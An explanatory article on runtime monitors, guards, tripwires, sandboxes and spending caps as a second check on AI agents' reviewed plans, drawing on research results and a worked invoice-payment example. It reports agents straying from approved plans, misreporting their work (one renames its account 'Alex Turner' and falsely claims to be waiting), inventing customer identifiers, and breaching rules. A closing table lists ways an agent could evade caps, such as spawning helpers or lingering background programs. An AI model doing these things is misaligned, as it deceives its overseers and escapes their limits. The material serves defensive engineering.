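# Runtime monitors and tripwires as a second check on reviewed plans

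## Why check a plan again while it runs

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system's actions or states while the system runs, and can raise an alarm, block an action or halt the run. A household circuit breaker is a simple example. It measures the current and cuts the supply when the current goes too high. Its cut-off point is a tripwire, a condition that stops everything when it is met, regardless of what was due to happen next.

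Developers now attach monitors and tripwires to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as database queries, emails or payments and carries them out through software tools. Many agents first write out a plan, which a person or another program can examine before the agent acts. This is called plan review. Runtime checks then check the same work a second time, as the approved plan runs. How much they add depends on which flaws get through review, and on whether the runtime checks stop those flaws or only the ones review would have caught anyway.

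### Separate roles for proposing, reviewing and acting

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, described this arrangement in 2023 as the open agency model. It contrasts with the older picture of a single AI agent that has its own goals, plans out of sight and then acts. In an open agency, generative models produce several rival plans on request, and independent critics compare them. Task agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a fixed time and budget, while separate monitors supply evidence for revising it. In his follow-up essay, *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler leaves the choice between plans to humans. He also recommends limiting the stakes of each step, arguing that language models usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

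The model suits long jobs that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler thought a single agent might do perfectly well at driving a car. The model describes roles but doesn't specify which systems fill them, so one capable AI system could write the plan, criticise it and carry it out under three different prompts. Separating the roles creates places to put a check, but the planner and the critic may still have the same blind spots.

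A more ordinary job shows where those places are. A company wants to move 1,800 supplier records from an old database to a new one and then pay its 140 outstanding invoices, totaling $420,000. An agent drafts a 200-step plan. The first 60 steps each copy a batch of 30 records, and the other 140 each pay one invoice using the new records. The finance manager and a reviewing model correct the plan and approve it on Monday. The agent starts work on Wednesday.

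### What review leaves behind

Suppose that each step of the approved plan has a 0.5% chance of carrying a flaw that review did not detect. That would be the case if 5% of the drafted steps had a flaw and review caught nine in ten of them. Each step is then free of undetected flaws with probability 0.995. If flaws in different steps are unrelated, the chance of at least one in the whole plan is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.

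A reviewer this careful still approves a flawed plan 63% of the time. To bring that down to 1%, the chance of missing a flaw at each step would have to fall to about 0.005%, a hundredth of what it was. These figures depend partly on the assumption that flaws are unrelated. If a single mistake, such as reading bank details from the wrong column, affects all 140 payment steps, fewer plans contain flaws, but those that do contain many.

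The 0.5% is only an assumption, and the evidence on real reviewers is thin. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people received AI-written plans for writing tasks, along with drafts that followed them. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. In the raw scores, participants judged the flawed plans less accurately than the sound ones. They accepted less flawed work when asked to name the assumption behind a step than when asked what would happen if a step changed. But neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt, and a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants reversed the ranking on accuracy. Supervising an agent's work directly is not obviously easier. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*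 (2026), participants missed small errors with large effects, and on one task ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong result.

Software can review plans more strictly than people do. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes each plan as a graph of states and tool calls, and an automated program verifier checks every path through the graph against written rules. One rule forbids an airline's service agent from cancelling a reservation before confirming that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. A plan that skips this confirmation fails verification before the agent acts.

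Agents still broke rules after their plans had been verified. On 50 airline tasks, agents working from unverified plans broke the rules 13 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 times with Gemini 3 Flash. With plan verification and a library of already verified sub-plans, the counts were still 12 and 22. They fell to zero only when a monitor also checked each tool call just before it ran. According to He and colleagues, a reviewed plan is not enough because the verifier may not manage to check every rule and the agent may stray from the plan. Straying probably accounts for most of GPT-5.4-mini's 12 breaches, since 65 of 68 plans passed verification in a test with the same model. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the monitor blocks exactly the breaches that the experiment counts.

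### What only the run can show

Some information does not exist yet when the reviewer reads the plan, such as what will have changed by the time a step runs. If a plan reviewed on Monday pays an invoice on Wednesday, the supplier may withdraw the invoice in between, or a colleague may pay it by hand. The payment step is then wrong, even though the plan has not changed.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows that a check can be out of date even a moment after it runs. The study ran sixteen kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting a user access, on the database system PostgreSQL while a second program changed the same records. When the software checked a record and wrote to it a moment later, and the experimenters forced a change in between, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same rate as with no check at all. When the condition was part of the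 write itself, so that no change could happen between them, none of 3,520 attempts was unsafe. The forced timing makes the 45.5% far higher than any natural rate, but the comparison still holds. Plan review has the same weakness because it happens very early, and a check protects only against what has already happened when it runs.

An agent may also depart from the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan and then act freely with the plan in view. Agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out their declared steps in order in 27% of simulated household tasks, 25% of programming tasks, and 45% and 68% of tasks on two web-browsing benchmarks. The share was lower for longer plans. On the first web benchmark, it fell from 39% for plans of four or five steps to 6% for plans of more than ten. The study used smaller open-weight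 models, and stronger ones may keep to their plans better. A departure can also be sensible when a step turns out to be impossible or pointless, but the reviewer's approval does not cover what the agent does instead.

An agent's description of its work does not reliably show when it has departed from the plan. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the action it performed.

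Totals are the third thing that builds up out of a reviewer's sight. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases each stay within the first limit but together exceed the second. People who work at a company in the field constructed this example, but Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Some were retry loops, which cost a few cents per attempt and can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The collection shows that such overruns recur but doesn't give a rate. A reviewer of the supplier plan sees 140 payments. If the bank's reply times out and the agent pays again, the run includes a 141st payment that isn't in the plan.

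In an experiment reported in *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent combined individually permitted actions into a breach of the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action served the user's task made no measurable difference, but one that took the combination into account stopped all the breaches.

A runtime check can help only if the fault is also detectable early enough. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 95 failed runs, using an AI model to annotate them. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap before it became visible in the result was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. So there was usually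 something to detect and time to detect it. Detection alone achieved little, though. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of runs, but no response removed the damage from the agent's working state.

Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A rule against editing user accounts would have stopped the agent at its first mistake.

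Runtime checks have gaps too. Suppose an assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. If it offers different meeting times depending on whether a busy hour is a confidential interview, it leaks the reason, even though each offer looks ordinary. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect this kind of leak, because the leak shows only when two runs are compared. Such monitoring also can't replace review when a rule concerns later steps. For example, one rule in the tests by He and colleagues requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A plan verifier can confirm that every route to the finish includes this step, but a monitor that judges one action at a time cannot ensure that it will happen.

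### Two checks and their misses

Using both kinds of check is an example of defence in depth, which means having several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Safety engineers often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes seldom line up. Each check can err by letting through a harmful flaw or action (a miss) or by blocking or reporting an acceptable action (a false alarm).

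In the database experiment by Zheng and colleagues, some guards blocked writes after harmless changes, and one missed hazards. Across 1,600 harmless changes, a guard that responded to any change anywhere blocked the write every time, and a guard that responded to a new version number on the record blocked it 80% of the time. A guard that tested only the facts relevant to the action never blocked the write after a harmless change, but it let through all five additional hazards that its written conditions did not cover.

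Suppose that plan review misses 10% of flaws and the runtime checks, tested separately, also miss 10%. Out of 1,000 flaws, review lets through 100. If the misses of the two checks are unrelated, the runtime checks let through 10 of those 100, and the pair together misses 1%. But the 100 are flaws that a careful reader overlooked, not a random sample, and whatever made them hard for the reader to spot may make them hard for the monitor to detect too. If the runtime checks miss 50 of the 100, the pair misses 5%. If they miss all 100, the pair misses 10%, the same as review alone, even though the runtime checks still miss only 10% when tested separately.

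The useful number is therefore the conditional miss rate, which is the share of flaws missed by plan review that the runtime checks also miss. In the 200-step plan, the chance that at least one flaw gets through is 63% with plan review alone. Adding runtime checks would cut it to about 10% if the conditional miss rate were 10%, but only to 39% if the rate were 50%.

Checks often fail together because of a common cause, a single fault or mistaken assumption that affects them all. In the airline experiment, the plan verifier and the monitor worked from the same written rules, so any rule missing from the list was missing from both checks. While auditing their results, He and colleagues found that some rules were wrong and others missing, and repaired them. Similarly, in the supplier job, if a forged invoice entered the company's books before Monday, the finance manager approves it as one of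 the 140, and on Wednesday the runtime check confirms that it is open, unpaid and within the approved total.

Other flaws in the same job leave traces that one or another runtime check could pick up:

| Runtime check | What it tests | A flaw it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | A condition that must hold at every state of the run | A batch fails halfway and 12 records vanish, so the records moved and the records still waiting no longer add up to 1,800 |
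| Guard | A condition that must hold before one kind of action | A supplier withdrew an invoice on Tuesday, so it is no longer open when its payment comes up |
| Permission boundary | A limit, enforced outside the agent, on what it can reach and do | The agent tries to delete the old database to free disk space, but its account can only read from it |
| Resource limit | A cap on a total such as money, time or number of actions | The agent repeats payments after time-outs; a cap of 140 payments stops the surplus, though some duplicates may already have gone out |
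| Anomaly detector | Distance from the usual pattern | A misplaced decimal point turns a $3,000 payment into $30,000, ten times what that supplier has ever charged |
| Model-based judge | A trained model's score of whether an action is acceptable | The agent emails a supplier to ask for new bank details, which no step of the plan calls for |
| Tripwire | A condition that stops the run outright | A supplier's account number differs between the old and the new database, and the run halts before any money moves |

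## Invariants and other rules checked at every step

Invariants and guards are written conditions that ordinary code can test. The same input always gives the same result, so an engineer can rerun a check to see exactly why it blocked an action. However, these checks are reliable only if their input is accurate, and some sensible rules are impossible for a monitor to enforce.

### One check from start to finish

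In the supplier job, suppose the agent has reached invoice 87, for $3,000. The company has given its runtime monitor two rules for payments. One is about order: the agent may pay an invoice only after the confirmation tool has returned "confirmed" for that same invoice. The other is about state: when the payment goes out, the books must show the invoice as open, and the payment must equal the amount due. In symbols, if pay(i, a) happens at step t, then

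- confirm(i) returned "confirmed" at some earlier step t′ < t, and
- just before step t, status(i) = open and due(i) = a.

Both rules are guards, because they apply to one kind of action. The check runs like this:

1. The agent proposes pay(87, $3,000), and the monitor intercepts the request before it reaches the bank.
2. The monitor reads the state. The books show invoice 87 as open with $3,000 due. The monitor's own list of confirmed invoices does not include 87.
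3. The monitor evaluates the rules. The state rule holds and the order rule fails.
4. The monitor blocks the payment and sends the agent a reason: no confirmation for invoice 87.
5. The monitor updates its memory. The blocked payment never happened, so the memory still shows invoice 87 as unpaid.

The agent can now call the confirmation tool. If the tool returns "confirmed", the monitor adds 87 to its list, and the next attempt at the payment passes.

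The monitor also tests an invariant, such as the total of 1,800 supplier records, after each action. If the total is wrong, the damage has already happened, and the monitor can only prevent more. A guard stops an action before it runs, but an invariant can do this only where the monitor can predict the action's result.

Every step of the check can fail. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, gives three requirements that go back to 1972: the monitor gets control at every relevant event, it blocks any event that would break the policy, and nobody can tamper with it. An agent that can also pay through the bank's website can bypass the check. When the check reads the state, another program may change the invoice before the payment is made, a weakness that Zheng and colleagues measured in their database experiment.

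The monitor's memory must record what happened, not what the agent reports. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built a monitor that marks a step as done only when it holds a receipt for it. Giving the agent an accurate record did not always prevent repeated work. In one episode, the agent had a correct checklist that marked a step as done. The user mentioned the step again under a new work-order number, without asking for a repeat, and the agent booked the work a second time.

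The checking code can also crash. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let the action go ahead in that case, so that bugs in the checks don't cause false alarms. For a payment, blocking would usually be safer, because a delayed payment is easier to fix than a wrong one.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The theory of enforceable rules comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider of Cornell University studied monitors that watch a program run and can intervene only by stopping it. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it, even an endless one, does so within a finite number of steps, after which no continuation can satisfy the rule.

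The order rule for payments is a safety property, because a run breaks it at the first payment that lacks an earlier confirmation. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because a confirmation may still arrive no matter how long a payment has gone without one. The monitor can therefore never detect a violation of that rule.

Basin (2012) restates Schneider's result as two conditions. A run's sequence of actions must be enough to tell whether it complies, and nothing bad may happen in any initial part of a compliant run. The leak through offered meeting times that Pandey and colleagues described fails the first condition, because detecting it requires comparing two runs.

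Monitors with more powers can enforce more rules. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) analysed monitors that can end the run, suppress an action or insert one. Such a monitor can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed" by holding back each payment until its confirmation arrives. If no confirmation comes, the payment never goes out, so the rule still holds.

This works only if the payment can wait. If "confirmed" means that the bank has acknowledged the payment, holding the payment back prevents the confirmation. Many agent actions have the same problem, because the agent needs the result of one call before it can choose the next.

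*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) examines which rules a gate can enforce when actions cannot be undone or held back. The gate sees each proposed action before it takes effect and must allow it, block it or replace it. A good gate is sound, meaning that the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is also transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes anything when the agent's proposals comply. Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which sequences of actions are still acceptable.

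One half of the proof constructs a gate that keeps track of the actions so far and refuses any action that would complete a breach. For the other half, suppose that the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks it even though every finite beginning of that run could still turn into a compliant one. At each step, the run up to and including the next action could still become compliant, so transparency requires the gate to allow that action. The gate therefore allows the whole run, which breaks the rule.

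The gate must allow the first payment, because a confirmation may follow. If none does, the money has gone and the gate cannot retrieve it. Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help, because the gate would then interfere with agents that were going to comply. Making the decision at random doesn't help either.

The company can get most of what it wants from a different rule that forbids any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This is a safety property, and it leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at any time. A monitor can detect when a deadline such as "every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is missed, because the rule fails at a definite moment. It can then raise an alarm, but it cannot prevent the failure because it cannot produce the confirmation.

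Ray's theorem assumes that the gate's facts are correct. A gate can look up whether an invoice is open and can check caps on totals, but deciding whether an email contains personal information requires a judge that can be wrong. Ray also proves a limit on checking the rules themselves. If rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can decide in general whether a given set of rules will ever block anything. Rules avoid this problem if their counters only go up and are compared only with fixed numbers. Software can then find the rules that would never fire. These restrictions still allow many practical rules, including "authenticate before access".

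### SafeGate: deriving the rules from hazards

Somebody still has to decide which rules a job needs. In April 2026, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues introduced SafeGate, a six-stage system that automates part of this work for robots that take spoken or written commands (*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*).

It begins with a hazard analysis. A language model receives the command, along with information about the scene, the user and the robot's capabilities. It looks for hazards at three levels (the task, the surroundings and the user) and in four categories: physical, psychological, operational and consequential. Consequential hazards are dangers that remain after an action goes smoothly, such as an object left where someone could trip over it. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the model might list a burn as a hazard and the daughter's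 age as a critical unknown. It also records how severe each hazard is and whether the robot can prevent it.

The next stage matches each hazard to a template in a human-written library that draws on an international safety standard for personal care robots. Each template contains conditions that prevent the hazard. Any hazard without a matching template is flagged.

A decision gate made of ordinary code then applies fixed rules in order:

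- It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, as with an order to throw a knife at someone.
- It defers to a human if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, if a hazard has no template, if critical information is missing, or if the model was unsure about a critical hazard.
- It authorises everything else.

For an authorised command, SafeGate fills in the matching templates and combines them into a contract of invariants, guards and abort conditions, which are tripwires that halt the robot. A contract for the coffee might require that the cup stays upright (an invariant), require that the daughter is sitting down before the robot hands over the cup (a guard), and halt the robot if somebody steps into its path (an abort condition).

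A planner writes a plan with these conditions in its instructions, and SafeGate reviews the plan before the robot moves. It simulates the plan symbolically, tracking where the robot is, what it holds, which objects are hot or sharp and how close people are. For a plan with actions a₁ to a_L and predicted states s₀ to s_L, the review tests three things:

- every invariant holds in every state sᵢ;
- every guard for action aᵢ holds in the state before it, sᵢ₋₁;
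- no abort condition holds in any state.

If a set number of repairs fails to produce a plan that passes, SafeGate rejects the command.

The final stage tests the same contract against what happens during the run. It checks guards before each action, invariants after each action, and abort conditions at both points. Any violation stops the robot, and the monitor refuses all further actions. The plan review can catch a plan that would carry the coffee past a toddler whose position is already known. If a toddler walks in later, the runtime monitor can stop the robot. Neither check tests for hazards that the first stage overlooked.

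Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 commands that experts had labelled as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. SafeGate authorised 77 of the 83 safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier systems based on written constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o, the model inside SafeGate, also authorised no unsafe commands when asked for a direct verdict, but it authorised only 43 of the safe ones. SafeGate's structured analysis therefore mainly reduced false alarms. On ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for more information, SafeGate asked in 28% of cases and GPT-4o in 91%.

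These results cover only the first three stages, which judge the command before a plan exists. A further test in a household simulator doesn't measure the runtime monitor either, because SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous commands before they ran. Obi and colleagues also tried the contracts, plan review and runtime monitor on a real robot. They describe the invariants as a useful shield but report no counts of violations caught, violations missed or false alarms. SafeGate is a clear design for two checks on one plan, but its tests do not show how much the second check adds.

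### AGENT-C: rules about the order of actions

A system called AGENT-C does have measured results for its runtime stage. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed it for rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. Its rule language has a small set of building blocks. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, *Seq* requires two calls in sequence, *Forall* restricts every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one. The order rule for invoices would look roughly like this:

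`Before(pay(invoice=i), True, c:confirm(invoice=j), i == j && output(c) == "confirmed")`

The word `True` makes the rule apply to every payment. Replacing it with a condition could limit the rule to large payments. Rules can also query the current state, for example to test whether a refund is going to the card used to pay for the order.

AGENT-C keeps a record of every call, its result and the relevant state. When the agent proposes a new call, AGENT-C adds it to the record and passes the whole sequence to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for any continuation that would satisfy every rule. If there is none, AGENT-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can discard only part of the generated text and have the model continue from what remains. If the retries run out, AGENT-C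 blocks the call and sends the agent an error message.

An *After* rule, such as one that requires a confirmation after each payment, shows the limit from Ray's theorem in practice. When the agent proposes a payment, AGENT-C lets it through because a confirmation can always follow. If the agent then tries to finish without confirming, the run ends in an error state. Someone can see that the confirmation is missing, but AGENT-C does not make the confirmation call itself.

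Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. With AGENT-C, every agent followed the encoded rules in every run. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 93% of ordinary retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B complied in 38% and 35%. In 17 retail tasks in which the customer sought something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request 29% of the time without AGENT-C and never with it.

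The perfect compliance is largely built in, as in the airline experiment by He and colleagues, so the effect on completed tasks is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80% of retail tasks within the rules, up from 77%, and Qwen3-32B completed 53%, up from 26%. Ordinary tasks took Qwen3-32B 44% longer, about 480 seconds instead of 333.

These checks depend on correct rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into AGENT-C's language, and the translated rules did as well as handwritten ones in a test with one small model. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Translating whole planning problems into that language is probably harder than translating a short list of rules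 about tool calls. Still, a mistranslated rule is dangerous because the monitor enforces it as strictly as a correct one.

### Enforcement and task success

Enforcement may lower the number of tasks completed, because a blocked action can leave an agent stuck. The usual source for this idea is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench with and without a verifier that had to approve each action. With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94% of the forbidden actions the agent proposed. But in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule.

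Adding the verifier hardly changed the success rate. Success within the rules was just as rare or rarer without a verifier, between 0% and 2.6%. The "tax" in the name was mainly extra computation, as the version with a planner and a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process). Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it rests on this one study.

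In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues reported a real change in the opposite direction. They put four small code gates in front of an airline agent's tools. One looked up a reservation and blocked its cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken made it eligible. With these gates, success rose by more than 10 percentage points for both a weak and a strong model. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain in September with a gate built from the same airline policy.

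| Study | What checks the action | Agent | Airline tasks completed, unchecked | Airline tasks completed, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | The agent's own model, prompted with the policy | GPT-OSS-20B | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| Sah and colleagues | The agent's own model, prompted with the policy | GLM-4-9B | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| Reddy and colleagues | Code that reads the database | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
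| Reddy and colleagues | Code that reads the database | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A gate built from the airline policy | A model with 235 billion parameters | 39% | 54% |

The studies used different versions of the benchmark, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The result for GPT-4o-mini is the best supported, because a repeat test with three times as many runs showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the test with GPT-5.2.

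Two design differences explain most of the contrast, and the first is the information available to the check. The verifier in the study by Sah and colleagues was the same language model as the agent, reading the same conversation. When a customer declined to give identifying details, one agent without a verifier made up "John Doe, 12345", and the tool accepted it. To catch this, a verifier must determine whether an identifier came from a real source, which is hard for a model to do from text. An audit found invented identifiers in 94% of all retail runs with GPT-OSS-20B. Two thirds of those runs had a verifier, so it must have missed invented identifiers in most of the runs it checked, however high its interception rate was for the violations it recognised. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing this part of the verifier with code that accepts an identifier only if an earlier tool call returned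 it.

The other difference is whether breaking the rule also makes the task fail. The benchmark counts a task as a success if the final database is correct. An agent that enters a false identity and then changes the right order still succeeds, so blocking the false identity can't raise the success rate and may lower it. An agent that cancels a ticket against the policy fails because the database is then wrong, and blocking the cancellation gives it another chance to succeed. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates to target this second kind of violation, which was common. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. Success rose from 14% to 33% on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. On the other 24, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

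Getting stuck was a smaller problem than the idea of a tax suggests. In the runs by Sah and colleagues that had a verifier, agents succeeded 18.7% of the time when they met a rejection but no tool error, and 21.3% when they met neither. Their system accepted an agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row. That would be a serious flaw in a real deployment, but it happened in only 28 runs. Agents do sometimes get stuck. On one task in the study by Reddy and colleagues, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

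Enforcement lowers task completion when the check blocks too many calls. In an experiment by Ray, a gate that relied on a small language model's judgement blocked 78% of calls. It cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but completed tasks also fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

A badly written rule in code can have the same fault. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked action with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but a gate for baggage charges was right only 2 times out of 42. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success, while removing any of the others raised it slightly, so nearly all of the benefit came from one good rule. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so the gain might be smaller on tasks they had not seen.

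Gates add little where the tools already refuse forbidden actions. On eight retail tasks with such tools, success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The difference could be chance, and a bug in one gate had blocked some corrected attempts. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no gain for a smaller agent that rarely broke the airline's rules. On another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from free text when a task was due. There, the smaller agent did worse when the gate's reading of the text was enforced than it did with no gate.

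## Permission boundaries and resource limits

A permission boundary checks only whether the agent's account may make payments at all, and a resource limit checks only how much it has already paid out. Unlike a guard that tests whether a particular payment is correct, neither requires judging whether the action is a good one, so neither depends on someone foreseeing the agent's mistake. If the account has no right to delete the old database, any attempt to delete it fails, whether the attempt came from a misread instruction, a forged email or a bug. The drawback is that everything inside the limits goes through, so a $5,000 cap allows a forged $3,000 invoice as well as a real one.

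These limits bound the damage only if the agent can't change them. For example, a $5,000 payment cap in the bank's settings holds as long as the agent cannot log in and raise it. If the cap appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent may lose track of it or reinterpret it.

### What the agent can reach

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. In the supplier job, the company can create one account for copying records that cannot make payments, and another for paying invoices that cannot edit supplier records. The database and the bank enforce these permissions by checking the account's rights at every request. An agent with an administrator's account could grant itself any right it lacked, so the permissions would not reliably limit it. An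 agent can easily end up with that much access when people let it work under their own account, because it inherits all their permissions.

Least privilege would also have stopped the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner". Someone would only have had to notice that asking where a file is doesn't require permission to edit user accounts, without predicting such a strange move.

A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access, and a short-lived one expires after, say, an hour. The issuing service sets the expiry time, after which the bank rejects the credential. If Wednesday's payment token ends up in a log file, a thief who finds it on Thursday cannot use it. But if the agent can renew its own token, the expiry doesn't limit the agent. Renewal should depend on something outside the agent's control, such as whether the finance manager's approval is still in force.

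An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a separate (often virtual) computer in which the agent can work without touching anything else. The software that runs the virtual computer enforces the isolation from outside. If the agent can change that software's settings, it can end the isolation, for example by attaching the company's real file store. A sandbox suits work that people can inspect before they use it. For example, the agent could copy all 1,800 records into a duplicate database, and someone could compare the result with the original before the company switched over. A sandbox doesn't suit payments, because a payment has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

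Many sandboxes need some network access. A network allow-list specifies the addresses that programs in the sandbox may contact, and a firewall or relay server blocks all other connections. Enforcing the list at the firewall or relay server is more secure than enforcing it in the agent's web tool, because the agent may have other programs that can open a connection. The agent can still reach other sites if it can edit the list or if a permitted service forwards requests to them. An allow-list also doesn't check what the agent sends, so it won't stop an incorrect payment to a bank on the list.

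Ordinary permissions are often too coarse for agents. A company may want an agent to pay only listed suppliers, for example. Progent, a system that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets developers attach such conditions to each of an agent's tools. A rule for the payment tool could allow a call only if the recipient is on the approved list and the amount is at most $5,000. Code checks each call against the rules before the tool runs and blocks any call that fails. Ray describes Progent as a language for privilege control backed by a solver, the kind of program AGENT-C uses to check its rules.

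Progent also lets a language model write the rules from the user's request and update them during the run. This saves work, but it gives a model influence over what the agent may do. If the model loosens the rules after reading a malicious web page, whoever wrote the page has in effect changed the agent's permissions. It would be safer to let the model tighten the rules without approval and have a person approve any change that loosens them.

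### How a payment cap adds up

If the company limits each payment to $5,000, an agent can still move $196,000 to one account by making 40 payments of $4,900, because the limit applies to each payment separately. Dantas and colleagues found the same weakness in runtime monitoring of agents generally, where guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run.

A running total closes the gap. Ray uses the example of a cap for each recipient on each day. Let it be $10,000. For every recipient k and day w, the gate stores the amount spent so far, starting from zero. When the agent proposes a payment of v, the gate tests

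spent(k, w) + v ≤ 10,000.

If the test passes, the gate adds v to the total and lets the payment through. The first payment of $4,900 brings the total to $4,900, and the second brings it to $9,800. A third would bring it to $14,700, so the gate blocks that payment and the 37 after it. The account can therefore receive at most $9,800 that day in payments of this size.

The gate keeps a separate total for each account, so the agent can send another $9,800 to a second account, and with 20 accounts it is back to $196,000. The cap therefore depends on who can create recipients. This is a problem in the supplier job, because the agent writes the new supplier records, including the bank details. The company could total payments by verified supplier rather than by account number, and freeze the records before the first payment. It could also add a daily cap of $50,000 across all recipients.

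| Limits in force | Accounts used | Payments of $4,900 that pass in one day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per payment | 1 | 40 | $196,000 |
| The same, plus $10,000 per recipient per day | 1 | 2 | $9,800 |
| The same two limits | 20 | 40 | $196,000 |
| The same two, plus $50,000 per day for all recipients | 20 | 10 | $49,000 |

Tighter caps delay legitimate work. With a cap of $50,000 a day, paying the $420,000 in approved invoices takes at least nine days. A supplier with four invoices of $3,000 each gets only three of them paid on the first day. Looser caps avoid these delays but allow a larger loss.

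More days allow more payments, just as more accounts do. Ray's version requires a trusted clock to supply the date, since an agent that entered the date itself could claim a new day with every payment. Even with an accurate clock, $9,800 can go out just before midnight and another $9,800 just after. A daily cap also doesn't limit the total loss over a longer period. If payments of $49,000 a day went to the wrong place for a week before anyone noticed, the company would lose $343,000. A cap on the whole job limits the total. The reviewers approved $420,000 when they reviewed the plan, so the bank should release no more than that.

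A payment that times out may still have gone through, so the gate should count it as spent until the bank confirms that it failed. Otherwise, a series of retries could exceed the cap without appearing in the total. The gate must also test each payment against the cap and add it to the total in a single operation. If two payments are tested at the same moment against a total of $4,900, both can pass, and the recipient ends up with $14,700.

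Caps on other resources have similar weak points:

| Cap | Where it can be enforced | What happens if the agent can change the setting | How the agent could exceed the cap without changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | The bank or a payment service | It can raise its own limit | It adds a recipient with a fresh total |
| Rate, such as payments per minute | A gateway in front of the tool | It can send everything at once | It uses several access keys, each with its own allowance |
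| Time | The scheduler that started the agent | It can extend its own deadline | It starts a background program that keeps running after the agent stops |
| Computation | The model provider, or a gateway that counts tokens | It can keep buying more | It starts further agents, each with its own budget |

Each limit should apply to the job's total use, so that new accounts, keys or helper agents draw on the same allowance.

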